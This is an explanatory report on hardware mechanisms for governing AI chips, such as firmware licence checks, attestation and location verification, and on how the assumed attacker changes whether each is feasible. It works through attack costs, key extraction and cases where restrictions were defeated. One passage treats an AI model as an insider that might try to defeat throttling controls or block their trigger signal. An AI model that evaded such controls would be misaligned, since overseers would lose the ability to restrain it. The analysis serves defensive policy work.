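# How the assumed attacker decides whether an AI governance mechanism is feasible

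## What a feasibility verdict says and what it assumes about the attacker

AI governance mechanisms are the technical and legal means by which governments, companies or the parties to a treaty try to control who builds and runs powerful AI systems. Many work through physical things, such as the specialised chips that run AI or the machines that store a finished model. Researchers, officials and companies often call such a mechanism feasible or infeasible. Its feasibility depends on who is trying to get round it, so the same design can be feasible against one attacker and infeasible against another.

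A licence check for AI chips is an example. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chip maker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts up with the chip and governs how it behaves. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, which is a small file issued by a regulator that allows that one chip a set number of clock cycles (the ticks by which a processor keeps time). Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles, about a week for a chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second. When the cycles run out, the chip stops until its owner supplies another licence.

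Suppose a firm buys its chips legally, lets the paperwork lapse, and neither knows how to get round the check nor tries to. The chips stop working, as the mechanism intends. A state laboratory with the same chips could open the packaging and alter the circuits. Petrie accepts that, without changes to the hardware, physical attacks could defeat the system, though they might need expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie still calls the design "technically feasible" for chips with common security features, which is right if the attacker is the firm, but if it is the laboratory, is right only in the sense that somebody could build the design.

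### Why governments look to chips

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Many AI chips developed from graphics processors, or GPUs. Most of the governance literature discusses Nvidia's H100, which newer models have since overtaken. A single chip cannot train a leading AI model, so developers use clusters, which are groups of chips in a data centre connected by fast links so that they can work on one job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses, and described data centres under construction that would cost billions of dollars.

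Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the cluster that trained it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats theft from a data centre as a serious loss. It warns that thieves could replicate a stolen model more easily and cheaply, and could also plant weaknesses in it.

Chips appeal to governments mostly because they are harder to copy than weights. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data and algorithms can spread around the world at almost no cost, while a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. Few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC leads in manufacture, and ASML supplies essential machinery. All three are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Advanced chips were also fewer than one in every 400,000 chips made in 2023,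 so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs draw enough power to be noticeable, and that regulators can count the calculations involved.

The United States already uses export controls, which are rules on what a seller may ship abroad and to whom. The Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended a licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on. A November 2026 rule limits countries' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The same rule requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*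 (2026).

These controls apply at the moment of sale. An exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of barred organisations, and then ships the chips. After that, neither the exporter nor officials can reliably tell who holds them, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Relying on the list therefore assumes a weak attacker, a barred buyer who gives its real name. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

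Hardware-enabled mechanisms would extend the control beyond the sale. These are features in an AI chip or its firmware, such as Petrie's licence check, that report on, limit or permit the chip's use. Some need new silicon, while others need only a software update that uses security features already in the chip.

### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

An owner who could replace a chip's firmware could delete the licence check. Secure boot is designed to prevent this. The manufacturer signs each piece of firmware it releases with a secret number called a signing key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. At start-up the chip verifies the firmware's signature, and if anyone has altered the firmware, verification fails and the chip does not start.

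An owner might still reinstall firmware from before the licence check existed, since that version also has a valid signature. Chip makers block this with a counter that can only go up, which records the oldest version the chip will accept. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has both the signature check and the counter, which is why a software update might be enough.

The regulator still has to find out whether the owner installed the update. It can do this through remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message proving to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. Each chip signs with its own secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. In Petrie's scheme, the message would ideally also show that the counter had moved, so that the owner could not go back to the earlier software.

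Most of the weak points involve keeping the keys secret. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key, or bribed an employee who could use it, could make fake firmware that every chip trusting that key would accept. An attacker who extracted a chip's own key in a laboratory could use any machine to sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. Ordinary bugs matter too, because if an official release has an exploitable flaw, a chip that is never updated past that release stays exploitable.

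Apple already uses features of this sort to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Both examples come from an earlier think-tank report, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which also warns that commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Google owns its chips and wants the check to work, whereas a company running smuggled chips would have physical access to them and want the check to fail. A good record in Google's data centres is therefore decent evidence that attestation can be built and run at scale, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a hostile owner.

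### The two claims inside "feasible"

A writer who calls a mechanism feasible claims that engineers can build it at an acceptable cost and soon enough to be useful. Readers usually take "feasible" to also mean that the mechanism will withstand people who try to defeat it. Writers often argue for the first claim without stating the second. Ansari complains that policy papers invoke "hardware kill switches" and similar mechanisms without asking whether anyone can build them, at what cost, how soon, "and against what threat model".

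Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", adapted from the readiness levels engineers use to track a technology from concept to working product. Such a scale measures how far a mechanism has been developed, so Ansari gives separate ratings where the attacker matters. One of the 20 is software that recognises AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic. In tests, such software has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari rates it currently deployable where the cloud customer cooperates, but only "near-term" where the customer disguises the work, because nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Remote attestation also gets two ratings. It is near-term if it builds on existing commercial hardware, but needs research if it has to resist a state that has physical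 possession of the chip.

The current argument in Washington over chip tracking has the same problem. The Chip Security Act, a bill under negotiation in late 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone somewhere they are not allowed. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this". The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Both remarks appear in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Researchers disagree just as sharply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that location checks in software look "both feasible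 and relatively cheap". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale".

These people are partly answering different questions. Foster's account is about what Nvidia can build. The IAPS verdict is also about what can be built, but adds that the result would help deter and catch smugglers. The objection in Tech Policy Press is largely about a different attacker. In the article's example, a chip in a Singapore server might be serving an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In the second case, nobody has moved the chip. A flawless location check would catch a smuggler who carries chips over a border but miss a barred customer who rents them where they are, so it could fairly be called either "feasible" or "infeasible".

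The Chip Security Act does not specify which attacker the mechanism must withstand. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "reliable verification" of illegal diversion, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have to decide whether to assume that the person hiding the diversion is a negligent warehouse manager or an intelligence service. In January 2024, CNAS had urged the department to choose the required security features by analysing specific attackers in different export settings.

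### Who the attacker is

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, what they want, and what counts as the defence failing. People tend to forget the last part, which can reverse a verdict. Suppose a laboratory spends months on one chip and gets it to run without a licence. The defence has failed if the licence was meant to protect the chip's secrets. But if it was meant to stop an unlicensed training run that needs tens of thousands of chips, one unlocked chip changes very little, unless the laboratory has learned how to unlock all the others cheaply. Petrie therefore gives the highest priority to attacks that someone could apply at low cost to thousands of chips.

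Specialists rank attackers on finer scales, but three types show most of the differences. A careless owner breaks rules through neglect and makes no effort to defeat a control. A motivated company will pay up to roughly what evasion is worth to it, but fears being caught. A state with physical access holds the hardware, can take it apart in a laboratory, and may not care whether it is caught. Each gives a different threat model for Petrie's licence check.

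| Attacker | Access and resources | Aim | The licence check has failed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Has the chips; no special tools or skills | To carry on as before | Chips keep running after their licences lapse |
| Motivated company | Has the chips, engineers and a budget | Extra computing power without penalties | Enough chips run unlicensed to repay the cost, and the regulator does not notice |
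| State with physical access | Has the chips, laboratories and time | Computing power for a national programme | Enough chips for a large training run work without licences, noticed or not |

The words "noticed or not" in the bottom row mark the difference between covert attackers, who lose if someone notices the attack, and overt attackers, who don't. This difference has little to do with skill or money. Companies are nearly always covert, since discovery can bring fines or cut off their supply of chips. States can be either. A government that has signed an agreement and wants to stay inside it has to hide its cheating, while one that has seized a foreign firm's data centre in a crisis no longer needs to hide. A tamper-evident seal may be enough defence against a covert attacker, provided that inspectors come and check it, but it does nothing by itself against an overt one. CNAS's January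 2024 report makes a similar division between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings.

The word "adversary" is also ambiguous. In Washington it suggests China or another rival state. The CNAS report uses it as computer security does, for "anyone attempting to circumvent or compromise an on-chip mechanism", including a company evading regulations. A reader used to the Washington sense could take a promise of security "against adversaries" to cover foreign intelligence services, when the engineer who wrote it was thinking of a cloud firm trying to save on fees. Careless owners are not adversaries even under the broad definition, because they are not attempting to circumvent or compromise the mechanism, so a mechanism that has faced only careless owners has not been attacked.

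Petrie has since proposed a sturdier licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check from the firmware into the chip's circuits, mainly to address theft and diversion. This makes an attack harder, but the three possible attackers are still the same.

The mechanisms fall into three groups. Chip controls govern which chips run, where and for whom, and include expiring licences, location checks and protection against tampering. Weight security is meant to prevent the copying of a trained model, usually by outsiders who must first break in or insiders who already have access. Verification lets the parties to an agreement check one another's AI work, and the party being inspected may well own the chips, the building and the power supply.

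## How attackers are ranked

The verdict on a mechanism can reverse depending on whether the assumed attacker is a careless owner, a motivated company or a state. An engineer choosing a defence also needs to know how much the attacker will spend, how many people will work on the attack and for how long, what they can access, and whether they mind being noticed. Security engineers have published scales that answer some of these questions since at least 1991, and AI governance researchers have borrowed from them and built their own. The scales measure different things, so two writers who promise protection against "the highest level" of attacker may mean quite different attackers.

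### Scales from security engineering

IBM proposed three classes of attacker in 1991, when it launched a sealed processor for protecting secret keys. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, reproduces them. "Clever outsiders" are intelligent but don't know the system well. They have only moderately sophisticated equipment and usually exploit an existing weakness. "Knowledgeable insiders" have specialist training, may have access to most of the system and often have very good instruments. "Funded organisations" can assemble teams of specialists, recruit knowledgeable insiders and design new attacks. The definitions don't specify budgets, team sizes or deadlines.

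Anderson calls the classes "a bit dated", because equipment no longer separates them. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild the circuits on a chip, rents for about a hundred dollars an hour. Clever outsiders can therefore use the same tools as funded organisations, which now include commercial competitors and university teams. People who are good at reverse engineering are still scarce.

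The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, scores the attack instead of the attacker. Evaluators give points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the design, and how hard it is to reach the device. The total determines the "attack potential", which is rated basic, enhanced-basic, moderate or high. Six months of work by several experts with custom-built equipment scores the same whether a company or a government pays for it. The weakness of adding the points together is that an attack that needs rare access and little skill can get the same total as one that needs great skill and ordinary access.

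FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, grades devices by their protection, so the reader has to infer what attacker each level assumes. Level 1 requires almost no physical protection. A level 2 device must show traces of tampering, a level 3 device must erase its secrets when someone opens its cover, and a level 4 device must detect an attempt to get in from any side. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels, and the first version of the standard used their lowest three as levels 1 to 3 and their sixth as level 4. This left what Anderson calls a "huge gap" between levels 3 and 4. Many of the better commercial products aimed for a level in between, which engineers call level 3.5. Anderson also notes that experts often find level 3 devices easy to attack, so a rule that required "level 3" protection for AI chips would be weaker than it sounded.

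The US Defense Department's scale has actual numbers for effort. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out three levels of assurance for the custom chips in military systems:

- **Level 1** covers attacks that take up to about six person-years of expert work, use public technology and need one easy point of access, such as an internet-connected network or a single American worker without a security clearance.
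- **Level 2** goes up to 50 person-years. The attacker may have to get into a network with no outside connection, or compromise someone who has a clearance.
- **Level 3** covers a national-priority programme that reaches several difficult points at once, possibly with technology that nobody has yet built.

A military programme chooses its level based on how much damage a failure would do, and must also defend against everything at the levels below. The guide measures all costs relative to what a state can afford, so the levels differ mainly in how hard a state would have to try. They also reflect what the attacker gains, so a cheap attack may not appear until level 3 if its effects are too weak or too hard to control to be worth much.

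This scale is hard to apply to AI governance because it assumes a different attacker. The attacker in the NSA guide works mainly in the supply chain, corrupting a chip during design, manufacture or delivery. The Defense Department owns the finished chip and wants it to work properly, whereas in AI governance the owner is usually the suspected attacker. A chip could meet level 3, with every step of its manufacture protected, and still be easy for its owner to open.

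### Scales built for AI governance

CNAS built its 2024 scale for cases in which the chip's user may be the attacker. In the definitions, reproduced by O'Gara and colleagues, attackers in a minimally adversarial context spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they will spend very heavily and "are indifferent to this being discovered". The definitions give no dollar figures. CNAS wanted officials to rely on chip mechanisms in the less adversarial settings first, and suggested that the Commerce Department base export licences for different places on the chip's security features.

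Secrecy matters this much because of some simple arithmetic. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, describes attackers whom the risk of being caught can deter. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies their idea to AI agreements. If *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

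*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by running unlicensed chips and lose $200 million if the regulator found out. Any chance of detection above 10% should deter it, so a mechanism that misses most violations could still work. But this depends on the company's own estimate of that chance, which may be too low. An overt attacker loses almost nothing by being caught, so even certain detection would not deter it.

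A drawback of CNAS's scale is that spending and openness rise together, so some attackers don't fit neatly into any of its three contexts. For example, a small smuggling ring beyond the reach of American law may have little money and not care who finds out, while a state secretly breaking a treaty may spend billions and care very much about staying hidden.

The research organisation RAND ranks attackers by resources. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, for people trying to steal a trained model. OC1 is one person with several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, and includes criminal syndicates and insiders. OC4 is a routine operation by a leading state cyber agency, with about 100 people, a year and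 $10 million. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the best such agencies, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The report pairs each category with the security level, from SL1 to SL5, that a developer would need to stop it.

Ansari's April 2026 survey of chip mechanisms sorts attackers into three tiers by type of actor. Tier 1 is commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting rules, who mostly attack software or disguise their work. Tier 2 is well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them, who can physically attack selected chips with equipment that anyone can buy. Tier 3 is nation states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. Ansari thinks a governance chip should make cheating cost more than compliance for Tiers 1 and 2, and should make cheating by states detectable.

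Both halves of that standard depend on assumptions about how attackers behave. Companies can buy more skill than Tier 1 suggests. According to Anderson, by the late 1990s people selling pirated pay-television cards were hiring commercial laboratories, which did much of their business analysing chips for patent disputes, to reconstruct the chips in genuine cards. A company that stood to gain enough from unlocking AI chips could presumably hire similar help. Ansari's standard for states works only against a covert attacker.

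### How the scales line up

The placements below are approximate, since most of the scales had other purposes.

| Scale | What it ranks | Careless owner | Motivated company | State with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM classes | Skill, knowledge and funding | Off the scale | Class 2 or 3 | Class 3 |
| Common Criteria | Difficulty of the attack | Off the scale | Moderate to high | High or beyond |
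| FIPS 140-3 | Protection in the device | Level 1 is enough | Level 3 may fail | Level 4 at least |
| Defense Department levels | Effort, access and value of the attack | Off the scale | Level 1 or 2 effort | Up to level 3 effort |
| CNAS contexts | Openness, with spending | Off the scale | Minimally or covertly adversarial | Covertly or openly adversarial |
| RAND categories | Money, staff and time | Off the scale | Around OC3 | OC4 or OC5 |
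| Ansari's tiers | Type of actor | Off the scale | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |

Nearly every scale leaves out the careless owner, who doesn't attack anything. This omission matters in practice because neglect may account for many of the violations that a regulator sees. Ansari's Tier 2, a non-state group in a permissive country, has no column of its own, but it is somewhat like a motivated company that doesn't fear law enforcement.

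The RAND row is the easiest to misread because RAND's attackers mostly start outside the target organisation and have to get in. A company that runs its own chips already has them in its building, so it may rank at OC3 for money but have access that an OC5 operation could spend years trying to get.

### Why one ladder is not enough

Suppose two attackers each want to extract the secret key from one of two identical AI chips. A small research group has its chip on a laboratory bench and $10,000, enough for about 100 hours on a rented ion beam. A state agency has $10 million and 100 staff, but can reach its chip only through a network connection to the data centre where it is running. Ranked by budget, the group is OC2 and the agency is OC4. Yet the group might extract the key, while the agency can't do so through that connection, however much it spends, unless the chip's software has a flaw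 that would release the key.

There is some precedent for small attackers succeeding this way. Anderson recounts that in 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed the working chip inside a Vasco Digipass, a device that generates login codes, despite the kind of wire-and-epoxy protection designers once used against intruders. An AI chip is far more complicated, so the group might well fail. The agency could also buy a chip or bribe a technician instead of relying on the network. But that would change its access, so the defender would face a different attacker from the one in the original threat model.

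But physical access to a device is not always more useful to an attacker than a software connection. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, a later processor with the highest FIPS rating of its day, and never found a way through its hardware. But they found that a programmer with access to the computer it was attached to could make it leak keys or bank PINs by sending a series of permitted commands.

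Ranking attackers by both capability and role works better than ranking them by capability alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) combines three levels of capability with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the ordinary user, and someone who modifies it by further training. The paper rates 20 ways of governing models in use against each combination. Against users, 13 of the 20 are adequate at low capability, 6 at medium and 3 at the highest, state-level tier. Against deployers, 9, 2 and 0 are adequate. Fewer defences are therefore adequate against a medium-capability deployer than against a state that is only a user, although the difference between two and three is slight. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but at each level of capability they show the deployer as harder to stop than the user, mainly because a deployer can move the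 work to machines that lack the controls.

### Attackers the ladders tend to omit

Most of these scales, though not the Defense Department's levels, rest on the assumption that the manufacturer made the chip honestly. Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they plant a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture than when they attack individual chips. A manufacturer could keep copies of the chips' secret keys or add a hidden circuit without breaking into anything. A government that agreed to let foreign-made chips report on its AI work would have good reason to worry about this.

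The concern applies especially to trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a processor that shield code and data from the machine's operator. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies hardware auditability as the biggest problem with using TEEs to monitor an agreement. It is hard to check that a finished chip contains what its designers claim and nothing else. A TEE can reduce the need to trust the operator, but the other party to the agreement still has to trust whoever made the chip.

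RAND's scale also omits the authority that holds the keys. An official who can sign licences could shut down a rival's chips, or unlock a friend's, with no budget, so the scale would place one of the most powerful attackers at the bottom. Ansari collects warnings that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries and that established AI companies could capture the regulator and use it against academic or open-source research. One proposed remedy would require several governments to approve certain actions, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

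Banks have already tried splitting a master key between two custodians so that neither could use it alone, with mixed results. Anderson reports that managers often gave both parts to a visiting maintenance engineer to save themselves the bother. In one case, a dishonest engineer persuaded them to type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke.

The AI model running on the chip may be an attacker too. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary access control assumes an accountable person is behind every program, and treats the program as legitimate if that person is authorised. An AI agent breaks this assumption because its aims may differ from those of the honest user who started it. It also needs broad permissions to be useful, and it runs in the same software as many of the controls meant to restrain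 it. The paper therefore treats the model as an insider threat, and criticises earlier hardware proposals for considering only people who should not have the chip.

One proposal is to slow the model down by restricting the chip's fast memory while it runs, using controls below the software level. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. Software cannot see or change the controls, so a model with full control of the operating system should be unable to switch them off.

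The simulations measured how much the chip slows down, and did not include anyone trying to prevent the slowdown. Ma and colleagues allow that a human attacker may have physical access to the chip, but assume that neither the human nor the model can alter its circuits, which excludes the state laboratory from the threat model. The throttling also needs a trigger, which could be detection on the chip itself or a signal from an outside authority. Detection would depend on advances in understanding what models are doing. A cryptographic signature would stop the model or its human accomplice from forging the signal, but if they blocked it, the chip would keep running at full speed.

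## What an attack costs, per design and per chip

How many AI chips an attacker can unlock depends on both its budget and how much of the work it must repeat for each chip. A laboratory might spend $10 million learning to defeat a licence check, then unlock every other chip of that model with a download, at almost no extra cost. Or it might have to repeat most of the work on each chip. The difference matters much more to an attacker who needs ten thousand chips for a training run than to one who needs a single chip.

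*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) made this distinction for internet crime. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it hits, while a targeted attack takes some effort for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley telling a conference that with scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible". Wouters, a hardware security researcher, separates the cost of discovering an attack on a device from the cost of carrying it out. A break-once attack, once developed, works on every copy of a device at almost no further cost. Wouters' examples are pirated pay-television cards and the add-on chips people fit to games consoles.

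### The cost formula

Let *F* be the cost of developing an attack and *v* the cost of applying it to each chip. Attacking *n* chips then costs *F* + *v* × *n*. If each unlocked chip is worth *w* to the attacker, the chance of being caught is *p* and the loss if caught is *L*, the attack pays when

*n* × *w* > *F* + *v* × *n* + *p* × *L*.

This is the earlier test for deterring a covert attacker, with the cost of the attack added. If *v* is less than *w*, the attack is worthwhile once *n* exceeds (*F* + *p* × *L*) / (*w* − *v*). If *v* is at least *w*, the attack is never worthwhile, however many chips the attacker has.

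The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $20,000 and the attacker expects no punishment, so *p* × *L* is zero. A software flaw costs $100,000 to find and almost nothing to use on each chip. A laboratory attack costs $50 million to develop and $15,000 per chip to carry out.

| Chips attacked | Value once unlocked | Cost with the software flaw | Cost with the laboratory attack |
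|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $50 million |
| 5 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50.1 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $100,000 | $65 million |
| 10,000 | $200 million | $100,000 | $200 million |
| 50,000 | $1 billion | $100,000 | $800 million |

Exploiting the software flaw becomes profitable at about 5 chips, while the laboratory attack becomes profitable only at 10,000. If a designer doubled the cost of developing the laboratory attack, the attacker would need 20,000 chips to make it profitable. Raising the attack's cost per chip by a third, to $20,000, would make it unprofitable at any scale.

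The number of chips an attacker has to break also depends on the mechanism. Someone stealing a model may need only one compromised machine that holds it. Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that separate clusters can each train on part of the data and then exchange averaged model updates. A few compromised chips could carry those updates between clusters, so the attacker would not have to break the rest.

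Some attackers don't need an attack to be profitable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent the unlocking of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with about $1 billion. Such a project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, more than three times the $30,000 price of an H100 in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). It may be willing to spend that much if it cannot buy working chips at any price, so the defence has to make the attack unaffordable as well as unprofitable.

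### What a penalty changes

In the earlier example, about a 10% chance of losing $200 million was enough to deter a company that stood to gain $20 million. The company would gain that much by exploiting the software flaw on 1,000 chips. On 10,000 chips, it would gain $200 million, while the expected penalty would still be $20 million.

A larger violation should be easier to detect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates the odds for inspectors who test a random sample of new chips for sabotage. If they test a fraction *s*, the chance of picking at least one of *n* compromised chips is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Testing one chip in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. The same rate of inspection in a company's data centre would almost certainly turn up at least one of 10,000 unlocked chips,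 provided the inspectors can find the chips and recognise an unlocked one.

Even certain detection may not deter a company if the fine is fixed. If each unlocked chip is worth $20,000, a company with more than about 10,000 of them gains more than the $200 million it would lose, assuming it gets their full value before anyone finds out. The penalty therefore has to grow with the size of the violation, or the regulator has to be able to take the chips away early.

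For a state acting overtly, *L* is close to zero, because fines don't apply to it and threatening to cut off future chips has no effect if an export ban has already cut them off. The state may also value each chip at more than the market price. If it values each chip at $50,000, the laboratory attack in the example would become worthwhile at about 1,430 chips instead of 10,000.

### Rohlf's condition

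In an essay, Rohlf (2024) argued that a hardware-enabled mechanism has lasting value only if defeating it is extremely costly and the cost grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. If every chip had the same memory-safety flaw, a common kind of programming error, one exploit would work on all of them. The attack could cost much more if the attacker had to use custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip.

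Rohlf assumes that attackers will find whatever flaws exist. The iPhone's security processor has largely resisted attack, but Rohlf expects anyone trying to defeat export controls to invest far more than people who unlock phones. Flaws are also hard to fix when the attacker owns the chip and has no reason to install a repair. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that, without a major effort, mechanisms built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair. Removing a flaw that someone found for $100,000 could cost $120 billion if it meant replacing 4 million H100s.

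The formula suggests that making an attack's cost grow in proportion to the number of chips is not enough to make it unprofitable, because any cost per chip above zero satisfies that part of Rohlf's condition. If an attack cost $1 million to develop and $500 a chip, it would still be profitable from about 52 chips upward in the example. The cost per chip has to be close to what the chip is worth. But the condition is too strict for a mechanism aimed only at companies, because a company with a lot to lose may decide against even a cheap attack.

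### When laboratory attacks scale

Ansari is less worried about state laboratories, and argues that their attacks "do not scale" because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for highly capable attackers. In the formula, *v* therefore stays high.

The security firm IOActive extracted data from the memory that holds secret keys in the RP2350, a cheap Raspberry Pi microcontroller. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) estimates that a skilled attacker with a rented ion beam would need one to two weeks to develop the method, then one to two days for each chip. One team would therefore need roughly 27 to 55 years to attack 10,000 chips, and fifty teams would need 200 to 400 days. A company would struggle to organise that in secret, but a state could do it.

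Attacking an AI chip would probably take much longer, because its circuits are finer and far more complicated, and the attacker usually needs the chip to work afterwards. IOActive only needed the data. So Ansari may well be right about attacks that require laboratory work on every chip, although given the RP2350 figures, "implausible" seems too strong a word when the attacker is a state.

The claim fails where chips share a secret, because an attacker would need to open only one chip and could then use its secret against all the others. IOActive considers products with a shared secret to be at substantial risk from its method, and products with a different secret in each device to be at little extra risk.

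Unique secrets don't always prevent this. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used a signed report from one genuine Nvidia GPU to impersonate another. An attacker could also copy the firmware from one chip in a laboratory and search it for a flaw that works on the rest. Rohlf thinks a state could probably do this. In that case the laboratory work is part of *F*, and *v* may be close to zero.

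The most valuable shared secret may be the regulator's private key, which a thief could use to issue unlimited licences. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* stores only public keys on the chip, so an attacker can't extract a secret from it. The paper recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each use of a key. But if a regulator divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would still unlock 10,000 chips, enough to defeat the paper's security goal. Separate keys would also help little if the regulator kept them all in the same place.

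### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already lost control of a restriction on its own graphics cards through a break-once attack. On 18 February 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would halve the speed at which its new RTX 3060 card could mine cryptocurrency, because it wanted the cards to go to gamers. Nvidia put the cards on sale a week later.

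In March, Nvidia accidentally released a developer driver without the complete limiter, which let the cards mine at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia's fix applied to cards shipped from mid-May 2021, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reported. Owners of earlier cards could keep using the faulty driver.

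Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards, and over the following year other programmers got the limited cards to run at up to 70% of their full mining speed. On 7 May 2022, the mining-software company NiceHash announced a full unlock, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed that the unlock worked on one high-end card and reported that it covered nearly all the limited models. By 19 May, people had partly or fully circumvented all three versions of the limiter, according to Harmer's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (2022). Nvidia itself later removed the limiter, according to a user's test that TechPowerUp described.

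NiceHash paid to develop the attack, and card owners then only had to install its software. A break-once attack can therefore let owners with no technical skill do what the experts who developed it can do. In March 2021 nobody had to pay to develop an attack, because Nvidia made the mistake itself.

The comparison with AI governance is limited because miners who removed the limiter did not face the penalties that a company would face for breaking export controls. The limiter also slowed many cards for about a year before the full unlock, and a similar delay could help a government that needed time to put something stronger in place.

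### How AI lowers the cost of finding an attack

Wouters also asks designers to consider how the cost of an attack will change over a device's lifetime. A chip that is secure when it leaves the factory may be much cheaper to attack a few years later, partly because of AI.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant cryptography, and mostly helped to manage the project. Chips use digital signature schemes to check that firmware or a licence is genuine. A team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica developed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers,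 according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The attack does not threaten existing AI chips, because larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to other signature schemes. But if someone found a practical attack on a scheme wired into a chip's circuits, they could forge licences for every chip that relied on it.

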